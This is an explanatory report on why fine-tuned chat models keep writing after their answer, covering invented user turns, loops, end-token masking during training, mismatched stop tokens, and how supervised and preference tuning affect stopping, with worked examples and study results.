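# Hallucinated and off-task text after the answer in fine-tuned chat models, and whether preference tuning removes it

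## What does it mean for a chat model to keep writing after its answer?

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to messages. After fine-tuning on example answers, some chat models give the required answer and then keep writing. They make up the user's next question, write unrelated text, or repeat themselves until the software cuts them off. Off-task continuation is text that a model writes after completing the required answer and that does not serve the request.

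In a public bug report on a Spanish version of Meta's Llama 2, a user asked in Spanish how much 3 x 9 is. The model wrote "3 x 9 = 27.", which was all the user wanted. It then added the heading "Instrucción" with a new question asking for the result of 3 x 9, and the heading "Respuesta" with the answer, 27 again. It started another instruction, but the output broke off one letter into the question. Very similar prompts, such as 3 x 2, worked fine.

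The two headings clearly come from the prompt format used in training. The model is a later version of Clibrain's *Llama-2-ft-instruct-es* (2023), and the earlier version's model card gives the format as an introductory sentence, the instruction heading, the user's request and the response heading. After completing its response, the model began the format again and wrote both a new request and a response to it.

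### How a chat model writes and stops

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running such models, emphasizes that these models only continue a sequence of tokens, with or without chat training.

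Two conventions turn that into a conversation. One is the chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking and where each turn ends. Templates differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The Mistral template puts markers around each user message, while Zephyr's puts a role marker before each speaker's message.

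The other convention is the end token, a special token that the model generates to end its turn. Papers also call it EOS (end of sequence), the end-of-turn token or the termination token. It is part of the model's vocabulary, so the model gives it a probability, its stop probability, at every position. Once the model generates it, the software halts and returns the text. Otherwise generation continues to the length cap, the maximum number of tokens the software allows. The cap is 128 in one of Hugging Face's examples and can be in the thousands for models that reason at length.

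In a formatted conversation, a user's turn normally follows an assistant's turn, so a model that keeps writing past the end of its own turn is writing where the user's next message would go. Hugging Face also says that if the software leaves out the tokens that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Developers teach a model to answer inside this pattern by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example answers token by token. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a common training tool, gives the loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

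$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ for the tokens of the example answer. The model predicts each answer token from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Each term is the loss on one token, which is about 0.1 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

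In one of Hugging Face's sample conversations, the user asks which is bigger, the moon or the sun. The example answer is "The sun." followed by the end token. If the tokenizer splits "The sun." into three tokens, the end token is the fourth target and adds the fourth term to the loss. So SFT does train a model to stop, but only through one term per answer, and only if the setup includes that term and uses the right end token. Hugging Face warns developers to match the end token to the template so that responses end correctly.

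Preference tuning usually comes after SFT and trains the model on judgments of answers, most often pairs in which one answer is "chosen" and the other "rejected". It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

Preference tuning can involve two things with similar names. A *reference answer* is the target text for a prompt in the training or test data, such as "The sun." A *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model, used to measure how far the model has moved during preference tuning. A training run may involve both if the developer uses reference answers as the chosen responses in its preference pairs.

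### Four kinds of extra text

**Invented turns and new questions.** The 3 x 9 case is one example, and a forum thread titled *Issue with LLaMA-3 Fine-Tuning* describes another. A developer had fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model to answer questions about a logistics product called Smartlog. When asked for the product's main purpose, the model wrote that it was to optimize logistics processes. It then generated questions about what challenges are common in logistics, how companies overcome them, and whether someone could give examples of successful implementations. These questions appeared in the same paragraph as the answer, with no heading or speaker marker to separate them. The developer saw this even when the example answer in the training data was short and direct.

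Such a model can keep writing for a long time. In the thread *Model gives itself instructions and keeps going and going and going?*, one reply suggested a stop sequence, a string at which the software cuts the output. Another user with the same problem said that no stop sequence kept the model from replying to itself. Someone in the Spanish thread had a model that kept adding a bracketed label for the user, and he cut the output there by telling the software to treat the opening bracket as an end token. This hides the symptom without changing the model, and it would also cut short any legitimate answer that contains an opening bracket.

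Writing a user's turn is not a defect in itself, but in the bug reports the models did it without being asked. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) deliberately elicits user turns by giving a model a question and an answer, opening a turn under the user's marker, and checking whether the model writes a plausible reaction to the answer. The paper treats a well-grounded user turn as evidence of what the model has learned about conversations.

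**Unrelated text.** Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested five instruction-tuned models on dialogues in which a system looks things up in a database for a user. They read about 20 failed dialogues per model. Two of the models, GPT-NeoXT (20 billion parameters) and OPT-IML (30 billion), wrote more than the prompt asked for in over half of their failed dialogues. Sometimes they continued the conversation for a few turns, writing the user's side too, but often they produced unrelated text or even snippets of code. The sample is small and includes only failures, so we can't estimate from it how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that the same models produced both invented turns and unrelated text on the same task.

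A chat model that keeps writing after its answer may repeat itself. The Smartlog developer followed a suggestion to end every training answer with the tag "END OF ANSWER" and to ask for the tag in the system prompt. The stray questions disappeared, but the model now wrote "A lot of services" and then the tag, over and over. It had learned to write the tag, but doing so did not end the turn.

Much newer models loop too. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) describes runs of R1-Distill-14B and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before a separate answering phase. In some runs the answering phase never ends, and some of these runs keep repeating "Wait, let me continue". On one geometry problem, R1-Distill-14B used all 8,192 tokens it was allowed and got no credit. With the intervention that the paper tests, it gave the right answer, 116, in 24 tokens. Most of the runs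 that hit the limit are marked wrong because they never put a final answer in the required box. These runs look like off-task continuation, but a run that never reaches an answer cannot contain text after the answer.

**Needless elaboration** stays on topic but adds more than the user needs. For example, a user who wants only a label or a yes-or-no decision gets it along with a caveat, some reassurance and an offer of related help. Whether the extra text is needless depends on what the user asked for. A sentence on why 3 x 9 makes 27 is useful to a child learning to multiply but unnecessary for someone checking a sum.

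Off-task continuation can be hard to tell from verbosity, which is wordiness inside an answer that still serves the request and ends properly. A new "Instrucción" heading shows exactly where the answer stopped, but elaboration has no such clear boundary. Hugging Face's documentation includes a mild example of verbosity, in which a small fine-tuned model, asked to name the capital of France in one word, replies with a six-word sentence and writes nothing after it.

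Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, tested whether the answering policy a model is trained on affects how readily it stops after a sufficient answer. Han trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same user requests, with example answers written to different policies: answer in proportion, add context and help to avoid saying too little, or give only the minimum. Each version was then given an already sufficient answer and allowed to continue. The proportionate version stopped at once in 62 of 100 trials, the minimal one in 63, and the version trained against saying too little in 48. The additions averaged only 2.5 to 4 Chinese characters, too short on average to contain an invented user question, and the confidence interval for the difference in average length just includes zero.

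Han annotated 80 full responses and found both excess content before a sufficient answer and continuation after one. Continuation was more common overall. The same policy can produce both, so word counts alone cannot distinguish verbosity from a failure to stop. The clear cases of off-task continuation are invented turns, unrelated text, and loops that follow a finished answer. Elaboration counts as off-task only when it no longer serves the request, and careful readers may disagree about when that happens.

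A strict scoring program may mark a right answer wrong because of any text that follows it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) follows a model through a further 200 billion tokens of pretraining, before any chat training. Scores rose on fifteen of sixteen benchmarks, with mathematics up by almost half. The other, a set of reasoning tasks called BBH that is mostly scored by exact match, fell from 47.3 to 25.1. Accuracy roughly halved even on questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The paper reports much longer raw outputs and traces the fall to a fault in how the pipeline trained the end token, although it had looked like a collapse in reasoning.

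### Two senses of "hallucination"

People often call an invented user turn a hallucination, which can be confusing because the word usually means a false statement. Hudeček and Dušek use it in both senses within one paragraph, for offering the user something that is not in the database and for "hallucinating user turns". A model can state a falsehood and still stop on time, and it can invent a user turn without stating anything false. In the 3 x 9 case, the model invented a question nobody had asked, but all its arithmetic was correct.

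Fine-tuning can also increase the number of false statements through a separate mechanism. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions and varied the share of facts that the model did not already know. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions fell nearly linearly as it learned them, so stopping the training early avoided most of the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer open models. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on facts the model had known beforehand dropped by about 15 percentage points from its peak. It held steady when all the training facts were known. They attribute the drop mainly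 to interference between similar names. For example, a model that learns that a made-up city, "Bergadena", is in Greece starts to give the wrong location for Milan. A penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier snapshot reduced the drop to about 2 points. The rest of this report covers invented text after the answer, which is a different problem because these errors do not involve the end token, and a model cured of them could still write the user's next question.

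The two senses overlap in long answers. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a thousand long, expert answers, many from question-and-answer forums. On some questions, the model began with correct facts but ran out of knowledge while it still had length to fill, and made up the rest. When they had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and trained again, the model invented less, though its answers sometimes lost depth. The made-up sentences still addressed the user's question, so they are false statements in a verbose answer. If the model had gone on to ask itself a new question, that text would have been off-task continuation, whether or not it was true.

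## Why does a model trained on finished answers fail to stop?

A setting in the training software can remove the end token from the loss, so that SFT no longer trains the model to stop. The model may also learn to produce one end token while the software that runs it stops only on a different one. Later training against a second model can undo the model's learned tendency to stop. Even without these problems, a model can fail to produce the end token once, and it then has to continue text unlike anything in its training data.

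### The end token drops out of the loss

Developers train on several examples at once, in a batch. All the examples in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills out the shorter ones with a padding token, which should have no effect on training. A component called the data collator assembles the batch and creates the labels, which are the targets for the loss. According to Hugging Face's *Data Collator*, the labels for ordinary language models are a copy of the inputs, except that padding tokens are replaced with -100, which marks positions the loss skips.

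Some models come without a padding token, and many developers reuse the end token. A guide in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* even includes the line of code that does it. The trouble is that the standard collator recognizes padding by its token number, so it also blanks out the real end token. Here is the earlier example answer, "The sun.", in a batch that needs six positions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
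|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, separate padding token | The | sun | . | end | pad | pad |
| Labels | The | sun | . | end | -100 | -100 |
| Inputs, end token as padding | The | sun | . | end | end | end |
| Labels | The | sun | . | -100 | -100 | -100 |

With the shared token, the fourth term of the loss is gone, and the remaining terms make stopping less likely. At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the end token's raw score is $p - 1$ if the end token is the target and $p$ if it isn't, where $p$ is the stop probability. Training moves the score opposite to the derivative, so it normally raises the score at the end of the answer and lowers it slightly everywhere else. With the end position masked, only the decreases remain. They are small wherever the stop probability is already small, so whether the fine-tuned model stops depends largely on how readily it stopped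 before fine-tuning.

The developer who opened the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation* had put end tokens into the training data for a small version of GPT-2. The loss fell steadily, but the model kept generating until it reached the length cap every time. The developer guessed that training hadn't adjusted the end token's probability enough. A later post in the thread says the problem arose because the collator masked the padding token. The falling loss didn't reveal the problem because masked tokens aren't included in the loss.

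The simplest repair is a separate padding token. Hugging Face's older manual, *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, warns that a model may not properly predict the end token if it is also used for padding, which conflicts with the advice in the company's other guide. The alternative is to mask by position. In *pad_token and eos_token are the same*, prudant asked how a model can know when to stop if padding uses the end token, and was told that the padding number could be anything, even -1, "as long as the masking functions understand that id means padding". That condition fails when the same number marks both padding and the end token and the masking function sees only the number.

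Hugging Face's current trainer still uses the end token for padding when the tokenizer has no padding token, but its manual describes masking the padded positions. One check in its *test sft trainer* pads a two-token example with the number 999 and confirms that only the added position becomes -100. Since 999 occurs nowhere else in the batch, the check would pass whether the trainer masks by position or by token value, so it doesn't show what happens when the padding and end tokens are the same.

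A model can still learn to stop when its end token is masked during fine-tuning, or may already be able to. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 noted that the recipes for one published model reuse the end token as padding, so the training should have masked the end of every turn. Yet both the SFT model and its preference-tuned version seemed able to end their turns. The post doesn't explain why. The model may have been able to stop before fine-tuning, or the developers may have packed several examples into each full-length block, which avoids padding and, with some collators, the masking too.

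The end token can also be missing from the data before masking. *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, by vwxyzjn, reports that some SFT models never learned to stop, and traces this mainly to preprocessing. The trainer might not add an end token after the answer when given a popular conversation dataset. This can easily happen with the sample code in Hugging Face's older manual, which joins a question heading, the question, an answer heading and the answer, and leaves the trainer or tokenizer to add any end token.

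The Llama 3 tokenizers may also leave off the end token, even with the relevant setting switched on, as a developer found in the thread *How to set the Pad Token for meta-llama/Llama-3 Models*. Another participant had seen the same thing, added the token by hand, and padded with one of the tokens that Llama 3 reserves for future use.

Truncation can also remove the end tokens from long answers. By default, Hugging Face's trainer cuts every example longer than 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. An answer that runs past the limit loses its end token, so the model is trained to stop only on shorter answers. Developers can catch all of these faults by printing the labels of a few examples, including a long one, and checking that the last label other than -100 is the end token.

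### The model ends its turn but the software keeps going

A model can learn its end token perfectly and still keep writing after its answer, because the software stops only at the tokens listed in a settings file. According to Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, a manual page for training software, the quickest test is to print the end tokens in the model's generation settings. If the list is empty, only the length cap stops the text. If the list lacks the token the model has learned to write, the settings file needs fixing.

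A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model can run past its answer because its settings list the wrong end token. According to *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the settings for the base versions list only an end-of-text token, while those for the chat versions list three end tokens, including the end-of-turn token that closes each message. If a developer fine-tunes a base version on Meta's chat template and keeps the old settings, the model correctly writes the end-of-turn token after its answer, but the software treats it as an ordinary token and continues generating. In the training conversations, a user's message usually came next, so the model may well write one.

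The Smartlog developer's "END OF ANSWER" tag failed for the same reason: nothing told the software to halt on it.

Hugging Face's warning to match the end token to the template applies to base models such as Qwen's, whose chat template ends each turn with a different token from the model's default end token. Developers have to specify the template's token in the training settings. If the model is already trained, they can add the right token to the generation settings instead of retraining. Developers can tell which fault is present by viewing the raw output with special tokens visible. If the end token appears right after the answer and more text follows, the model is producing the token correctly and the generation settings are wrong.

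### Training against a model with a different end token

Correct settings don't help if later training destroys the model's own tendency to stop. Yang and colleagues found this in on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model grades each token. Unlike in SFT, the student learns from its own text instead of example answers. But the students were base models and the teachers were chat models, so they had different end tokens, much as a base model's end token differs from a chat template's.

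For each token $y_t$ that the student writes after the text $s_t$, the training signal is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that the model in question gives the token. A positive signal makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The main experiment paired a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the student, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model, the teacher, on mathematics problems. Early in training, the student gave its own end-of-text token a probability of about 0.8 at the end of a response. The teacher also favored stopping there, but with the chat template's end-of-message token. If the teacher gives the student's token a probability of 0.001, the signal is $\log(0.001/0.8)$, or about -6.7. Training therefore penalizes the student for the token it used,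 even though it stopped in the right place. Over the run, the student's probability of writing that token fell to near zero, and responses grew until many reached the 7,168-token limit.

The student couldn't switch to the teacher's token because it gave that token a probability of only about $10^{-11}$, and the method gives feedback only on tokens the student writes. The run had 200 steps of 64 responses. Even if every response had reached the length cap, with the same probability at every position, the student would have written the token an expected 0.001 times or so in the entire run.

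The results clearly show text continuing after a finished answer. On one competition problem, a trained student model reached the correct answer, 5, after 1,094 tokens. It then wrote another 7,098 tokens, including 704 copies of a "Final Answer" block, and never produced an end token.

Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by making the software halt on either token while the student writes, but response length changed in nearly the same way as before. The student almost never wrote the added token, and the penalty on its own token remained.

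What worked was changing the signal. They pooled the end tokens into a single action, stopping, and compared the two models' total probabilities for it:

$$\bar{\pi}(\text{STOP} \mid s_t) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \pi(e \mid s_t)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of tokens that end a response. If the student's total is 0.8 and the teacher's is 0.9, the signal is now $\log(0.9/0.8)$, or about +0.12, and training mildly encourages the student to stop. Two other corrections did about as well on Qwen3. One credited all of the teacher's stopping probability to the student's own token, and the other also barred the student from using any other end token. Both require the developer to pick one token as the official one, which pooling avoids.

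Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 pair and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 pair. Without the correction, the stop probability collapsed in both. Gemma is the more instructive case because its base and chat versions had learned to favor different end tokens even though both list the same two, so comparing their settings files would not reveal the mismatch. With pooling, the Gemma student recovered its ability to stop and still favored its own end token. Qwen3 and Gemma came fairly close to their teachers' response lengths, while Llama's responses exceeded its teacher's by a wider margin.

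The mismatch carries over to SFT, but the trap mostly doesn't. In SFT the desired end token is in the labels, so the model gets feedback on it however unlikely it is. A target with a probability of $10^{-11}$ adds about 25 to the loss, and the gradient that raises its probability is close to its maximum. A model should therefore learn a new end token quickly, provided the token isn't masked.

Runs with K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each training stage, support this. The pretrained checkpoint and the finished chat model favored different end tokens. Most of the change came in midtraining, between pretraining and SFT, and the SFT checkpoint was already close to the finished model. When Yang and colleagues used the midtraining and SFT checkpoints as students, stopping stayed stable without any correction.

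The pretrained checkpoint, by contrast, already gave the teacher's end token a workable probability, so ordinary distillation switched it to that token. Late in the run, however, its stop probability fell again, and almost every response reached the length cap. The same thing happened more gradually with pooling, so the choice of end token can't explain the collapse. This run lasted 400 steps and the stable runs only 200, so the stable runs might also have collapsed with more training.

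Yang and colleagues have no firm explanation for the late collapse, but they do prove that this kind of distillation gives too little weight to stopping. It judges each token by itself and ignores how far the student will stray from the teacher later in the response. Stopping leaves no later text to go wrong, and continuing does. An objective that counted the whole response would therefore push harder for stopping, by

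$$p(s)\,C(s) \ge 0$$

where $p(s)$ is the current stop probability and $C(s)$ is the expected future mismatch from carrying on. The result is about a relative bias, and the token-by-token signal can still favor stopping. They offer it as a plausible contributor to the temporary growth in length early in the corrected runs, and more tentatively to the late collapse.

### A missed stop compounds

During SFT, the text before each token is always correct, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When it writes its own answer and fails to stop, the answer is followed by text that never follows an answer in the training data. The model was not trained to stop at that point, and each further token takes it further from familiar text.

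How long the model continues after a missed stop depends on its probability of stopping at each token of this unfamiliar text. If the probability is 0.01, the model writes about 100 more tokens on average. If it is 0.00001, the response will nearly always run to a cap of several thousand tokens. A model that rarely misses a stop can therefore still produce some very long responses.

Yang and colleagues gave one of the distilled Qwen3 students a logarithm problem whose answer is 25. The student reached the answer in 759 tokens, boxed it, and then started an unnecessary check. It tried x = 5 and y = 5, found that they didn't satisfy the equations, looked for other values, and ended up writing "Let's try x = 2, y = 12.5" 371 times. Distillation had damaged this student's ability to stop, so the example isn't evidence of how often SFT models drift, but it shows how a reasonable-looking next step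 can lead from a correct answer into a loop.

The method of choosing tokens can make a model less likely to stop. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proved that such a method can produce endless text even from a model that gives all endless text a probability of zero. The paper's definition of a recurrent language model includes transformers, the design behind today's chat models.

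Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.1 at every position, and some other token always has 0.2. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the text ends after ten tokens on average, and the chance of getting through $t$ tokens without stopping is $0.9^t$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. If the software instead always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), it never picks the end token and the text never ends.

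The theorem covers every method that discards at least the least likely token at each step. These methods include greedy decoding, top-k sampling (which draws from the k most likely tokens), and nucleus sampling (which draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold). Welleck and colleagues proved the theorem by building a network that always ranks the end token last but keeps its probability above a fixed minimum. This only proves that such models exist, so they also tested trained ones.

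Researchers trained small networks on Wikipedia text and counted continuations longer than 1,500 tokens, over ten times the longest training sequence. With greedy decoding, 12.35% of continuations from a simple recurrent network exceeded that length, as did 1.53% from a stronger type, the LSTM. None did when tokens were drawn at random from the full distribution. The models were the same, so the difference comes from how the software chose tokens. With greedy decoding, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia with an end token after every passage failed to finish within 500 tokens in 37.91% of cases.

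If SFT worked, the end token should rank first when the chat model's answer is complete, and greedy decoding will pick it. But if training masked the end token, or the model has already missed a stop, the end token may keep some probability but rank too low for the software to include it among the candidates.

Welleck and colleagues proposed two repairs. The lighter one always keeps the end token among the candidates in top-k or nucleus sampling. The other is a self-terminating model, whose stop probability can only rise as the text gets longer:

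$$p_t(\text{end}) = 1 - \prod_{t'=0}^{t} \sigma_{t'}, \qquad \sigma_{t'} \le 1 - \varepsilon$$

The network computes $\sigma_{t'}$ at each step, and the developer chooses the small constant $\varepsilon$. Each step multiplies the probability of carrying on by at most $1-\varepsilon$. For GPT-2, $\varepsilon$ was set to 0.0025, which brings the stop probability above one half by about the 277th token at the latest. Greedy decoding must then choose the end token. All the test continuations ended within the limit, but the method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 20.92 to 27.25.

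That guarantee does not ensure that the model stops in the right place. A fixed limit of 277 tokens would cut off many good answers, and a model that reasons for thousands of tokens would need a far smaller $\varepsilon$, which would also let a loop run for thousands of tokens. The text can also be bad even if it ends. One self-terminating network, continuing a sentence about the Chinese poet Du Fu, described him as "a member of the Order of the Order of the Order" and kept repeating the phrase before it finished the sentence and stopped.

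Welleck and colleagues suspected that the deeper cause is that the model never generates text during training. They suggested training it on its own output but didn't test this. On-policy distillation trains a model this way, and it can make stopping much worse, as it did in the runs with mismatched end tokens. Training on its own output helps a model stop only if the training signal rewards stopping.

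### What lies past the end token

When a model runs past its end token, what it writes depends on what followed that token in training, which in a multi-turn conversation is the user's next message. For conversations in this format, Hugging Face's trainer by default computes the loss over the whole conversation, including user messages, so the model is trained directly to write them. Developers can instead restrict the loss to the assistant's messages.

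*Beyond the Assistant Turn* had open-weight models answer questions from five benchmarks and then write the user's next turn, always choosing the most likely token. A second model classified only 2.1% of the user turns from Qwen3.5, 4.2% from OpenAI's gpt-oss and 1.9% from GLM-4.7 as plausible follow-ups.

The model families failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 repeated the original prompt in 78.5% of cases. For example, when asked how many people John lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 and beat 80% of them, the 27-billion-parameter model correctly answered 4, then wrote a user turn that repeated the question word for word. The gpt-oss models mostly restated the assistant's turn (70.2%), often as leaked reasoning about whether the answer met the format rules. GLM-4.7's most common output was planning text (43%), such as an account of the "thinking process" behind the answer it had just given.

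The repeated prompts look a lot like the Spanish bug report, in which the model answered 3 x 9 and then asked for 3 x 9 again. The likeness is only a clue, because the study opened the user's turn for the models, whereas a model that misses its end token may carry on within its own turn. When the software drew tokens at random instead of producing the most likely text, the same Qwen3.5 model's rate of plausible follow-ups on grade-school mathematics rose from 0% to 22%.

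One explanation the study considers is training on single exchanges. If nearly every user message in the training data opens a conversation, a model would naturally write a new question under the user's marker. To test this, the study fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on about 5,000 multi-turn examples, with the loss computed only on the assistant's turns. Plausible follow-ups on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 1% to 48%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. The conversations in the training data can therefore change what a model writes as the user, even when the loss excludes user messages.

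## Does supervised fine-tuning cause the problem or cure it?

Studies that test a model on the same prompts before and after SFT mostly find that SFT teaches it to stop, at least on tasks where the answer has an obvious end. SFT can sometimes cause the problem, though. Training with a masked end token, for example, slightly lowers the model's tendency to stop. Developers often blame fine-tuning because they first notice the fault afterwards, but it may have been there before. Only testing the same prompts before training can show whether it was.

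### Invented exam questions before fine-tuning

In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. Each response had to name the area of law, choose one of four options and explain the choice. They tested the models on 200 questions before training and again after training on between one and 225 questions from each of seven areas of law.

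Before training, Llama 2 sometimes answered the question, then wrote a new exam question with its own options and answer, and continued until it reached the length cap. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also often repeated themselves up to the cap. On a question about a tenant who arrived to find the previous tenant still there, one explanation cycled through the same few sentences and never reached an answer. The Llama 3 model had already been instruction-tuned, but that had not prevented such loops on this task.

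The loop did more harm when the prompt asked for the explanation first, because it could use up the whole response before the model chose an option. If the option came first, the model had already answered when the loop began.

Fernandes and colleagues no longer saw the loops after SFT on seven questions, one per area. They report only that SFT "mitigated" the invented questions, and they give no rates for either problem.

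They do report how often their software failed to extract the chosen option. For Llama 2, the failure rate fell from 42.7% to 31.0% with one training question per area and to 5.3% with ten. For Llama 3, it fell from 30.5% to 12.5% and then 1.6%. This rate is a poor measure of how often the models failed to stop. The software removed invented questions, so a response that contained one could still pass. Llama 3 often failed because it repeated the prompt before answering, which is a different problem. And nearly a third of Llama 2's responses still failed after the loops had gone. The evidence that SFT cured the loops therefore comes from the researchers' own reading of the outputs.

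### Measuring the overrun in code completion

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage from extra text in code infilling by cutting each output to the right length and scoring it again. In code infilling, the task behind autocomplete in code editors, the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes what belongs in between. If it writes the right line and then keeps going, the completion is wrong.

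The study mainly aimed to reduce false content, such as calls to functions that don't exist. Its training set has about 100,000 gaps in public code, across eight programming languages. The target for each gap is the developer's own code, which ends exactly where the gap ends.

The main test is Delulu, a benchmark with 1,950 gaps. Exact match is the percentage of outputs identical to the developer's code, ignoring spacing. Erfanian and colleagues scored each output as the model produced it, and again after cutting it to the number of lines in the developer's code. For example, an output with the correct line followed by two stray ones matches only after the cut.

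Before SFT, cutting the output by lines raised the exact match of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 45.9% to 52.0%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version from 42.9% to 48.8%. After SFT, it added only 0.5 and 0.1 points, because the fine-tuned models stopped at the end of the gap and left almost nothing to cut. These figures may understate how far the models overran before SFT, since cutting by lines doesn't remove extra text on the last correct line.

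Comparing the two scores also shows how much of the improvement came from stopping and how much from better code. SFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's exact match by 18.8 points on uncut outputs but by only 13.0 points after cutting, so about 30% of the gain came from stopping. On another benchmark, where the gaps are whole blocks of code, stopping accounted for all of the gain. SFT raised exact match from 12.4% to 26.3%, but cutting the original model's outputs would have raised it to 30.1%. The fine-tuned model stopped in the right place there but wrote slightly worse code. Cutting isn't a practical alternative to SFT because it requires knowing the length of the correct answer.

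The Qwen models described as "base" in the study had also been instruction-tuned, which left them prone to overrun on this task. The same SFT also worked on two models without instruction tuning, CodeLlama and StarCoder2. CodeLlama had the worst overrun on Delulu. Before SFT, cutting the overrun nearly doubled its exact match, from 23.6% to 46.2%. After SFT, cutting made almost no difference (58.7% and 58.8%).

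### The same data with preference tuning

Erfanian and colleagues also compared SFT with two kinds of preference tuning. For each gap, an OpenAI model wrote a plausible but wrong version of the developer's code, for instance by replacing a method's name with an invented one. Preference tuning used the developer's code, which was the reference answer, as the chosen answer and the wrong version as the rejected one.

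Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a reference model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) needs no reference model. It keeps the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer and adds a term that favors it over the rejected one.

The table gives the results on Delulu. Edit similarity runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for matching characters. It falls when an output is much longer than the developer's code, so it can reveal overrun even when the code is wrong.

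| Model and training | Exact match, as produced | Exact match, cut | Edit similarity, as produced | Edit similarity, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 45.9% | 52.0% | 0.695 | 0.798 |
| 3B, SFT | 58.7% | 59.2% | 0.833 | 0.835 |
| 3B, ORPO | 59.7% | 59.9% | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 3B, DPO | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.288 | 0.554 |
| 7B, before training | 42.9% | 48.8% | 0.628 | 0.770 |
| 7B, SFT | 61.7% | 61.8% | 0.852 | 0.850 |
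| 7B, ORPO | 62.4% | 62.4% | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| 7B, DPO | 24.2% | 25.8% | 0.362 | 0.624 |

ORPO did about as well as SFT, while DPO left both models much worse than before training. Erfanian and colleagues blame over-long outputs for the drop. They argue that DPO can push the model toward any completion that differs from the rejected one, including one that runs past the gap. SFT trains the model on the short correct completion and its ending.

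The DPO models wrote a lot of extra text after the answer, as the large rise in edit similarity after cutting it shows. But this explains little of the fall in exact match, because DPO also made the code itself worse. Cutting the larger DPO model's outputs raised exact match by only 1.6 points, to 25.8%, about half what the original model scored after the same cut.

The preference pairs may have taught the models little about stopping. The wrong version usually differs from the right one by a single name and ends in the same place, so comparing them gives almost no information about where to stop. ORPO's pairs have the same weakness, but its SFT loss directly trains the model to stop at the end of the right version. This explanation is untested because the study didn't measure stop probabilities. The study also reports only one DPO run for each model size.

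DPO did help on the blocks of code, where the original 7-billion-parameter model had also overrun badly. It raised exact match from 12.4% to 19.6%, though SFT did better. The study treats DPO and SFT as alternatives, so it doesn't show how DPO would affect a model that SFT had already taught to stop.

### Shorter answers and fewer runaway responses

SFT can also shorten answers to ordinary factual questions. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model separately on three question sets with short reference answers. They used full SFT, which updates all the model's weights, and three low-rank methods, which train a small number of added weights. They also tested putting sample questions and answers in the prompt without training. The table gives the model's average answer length in tokens.

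| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.07 | 11.92 | 9.29 |
| Samples in the prompt, no training | 5.89 | 10.92 | 4.16 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 4.66–4.98 | 5.29–5.39 | 6.01–6.41 |
| Full SFT | 4.02 | 4.43 | 5.28 |

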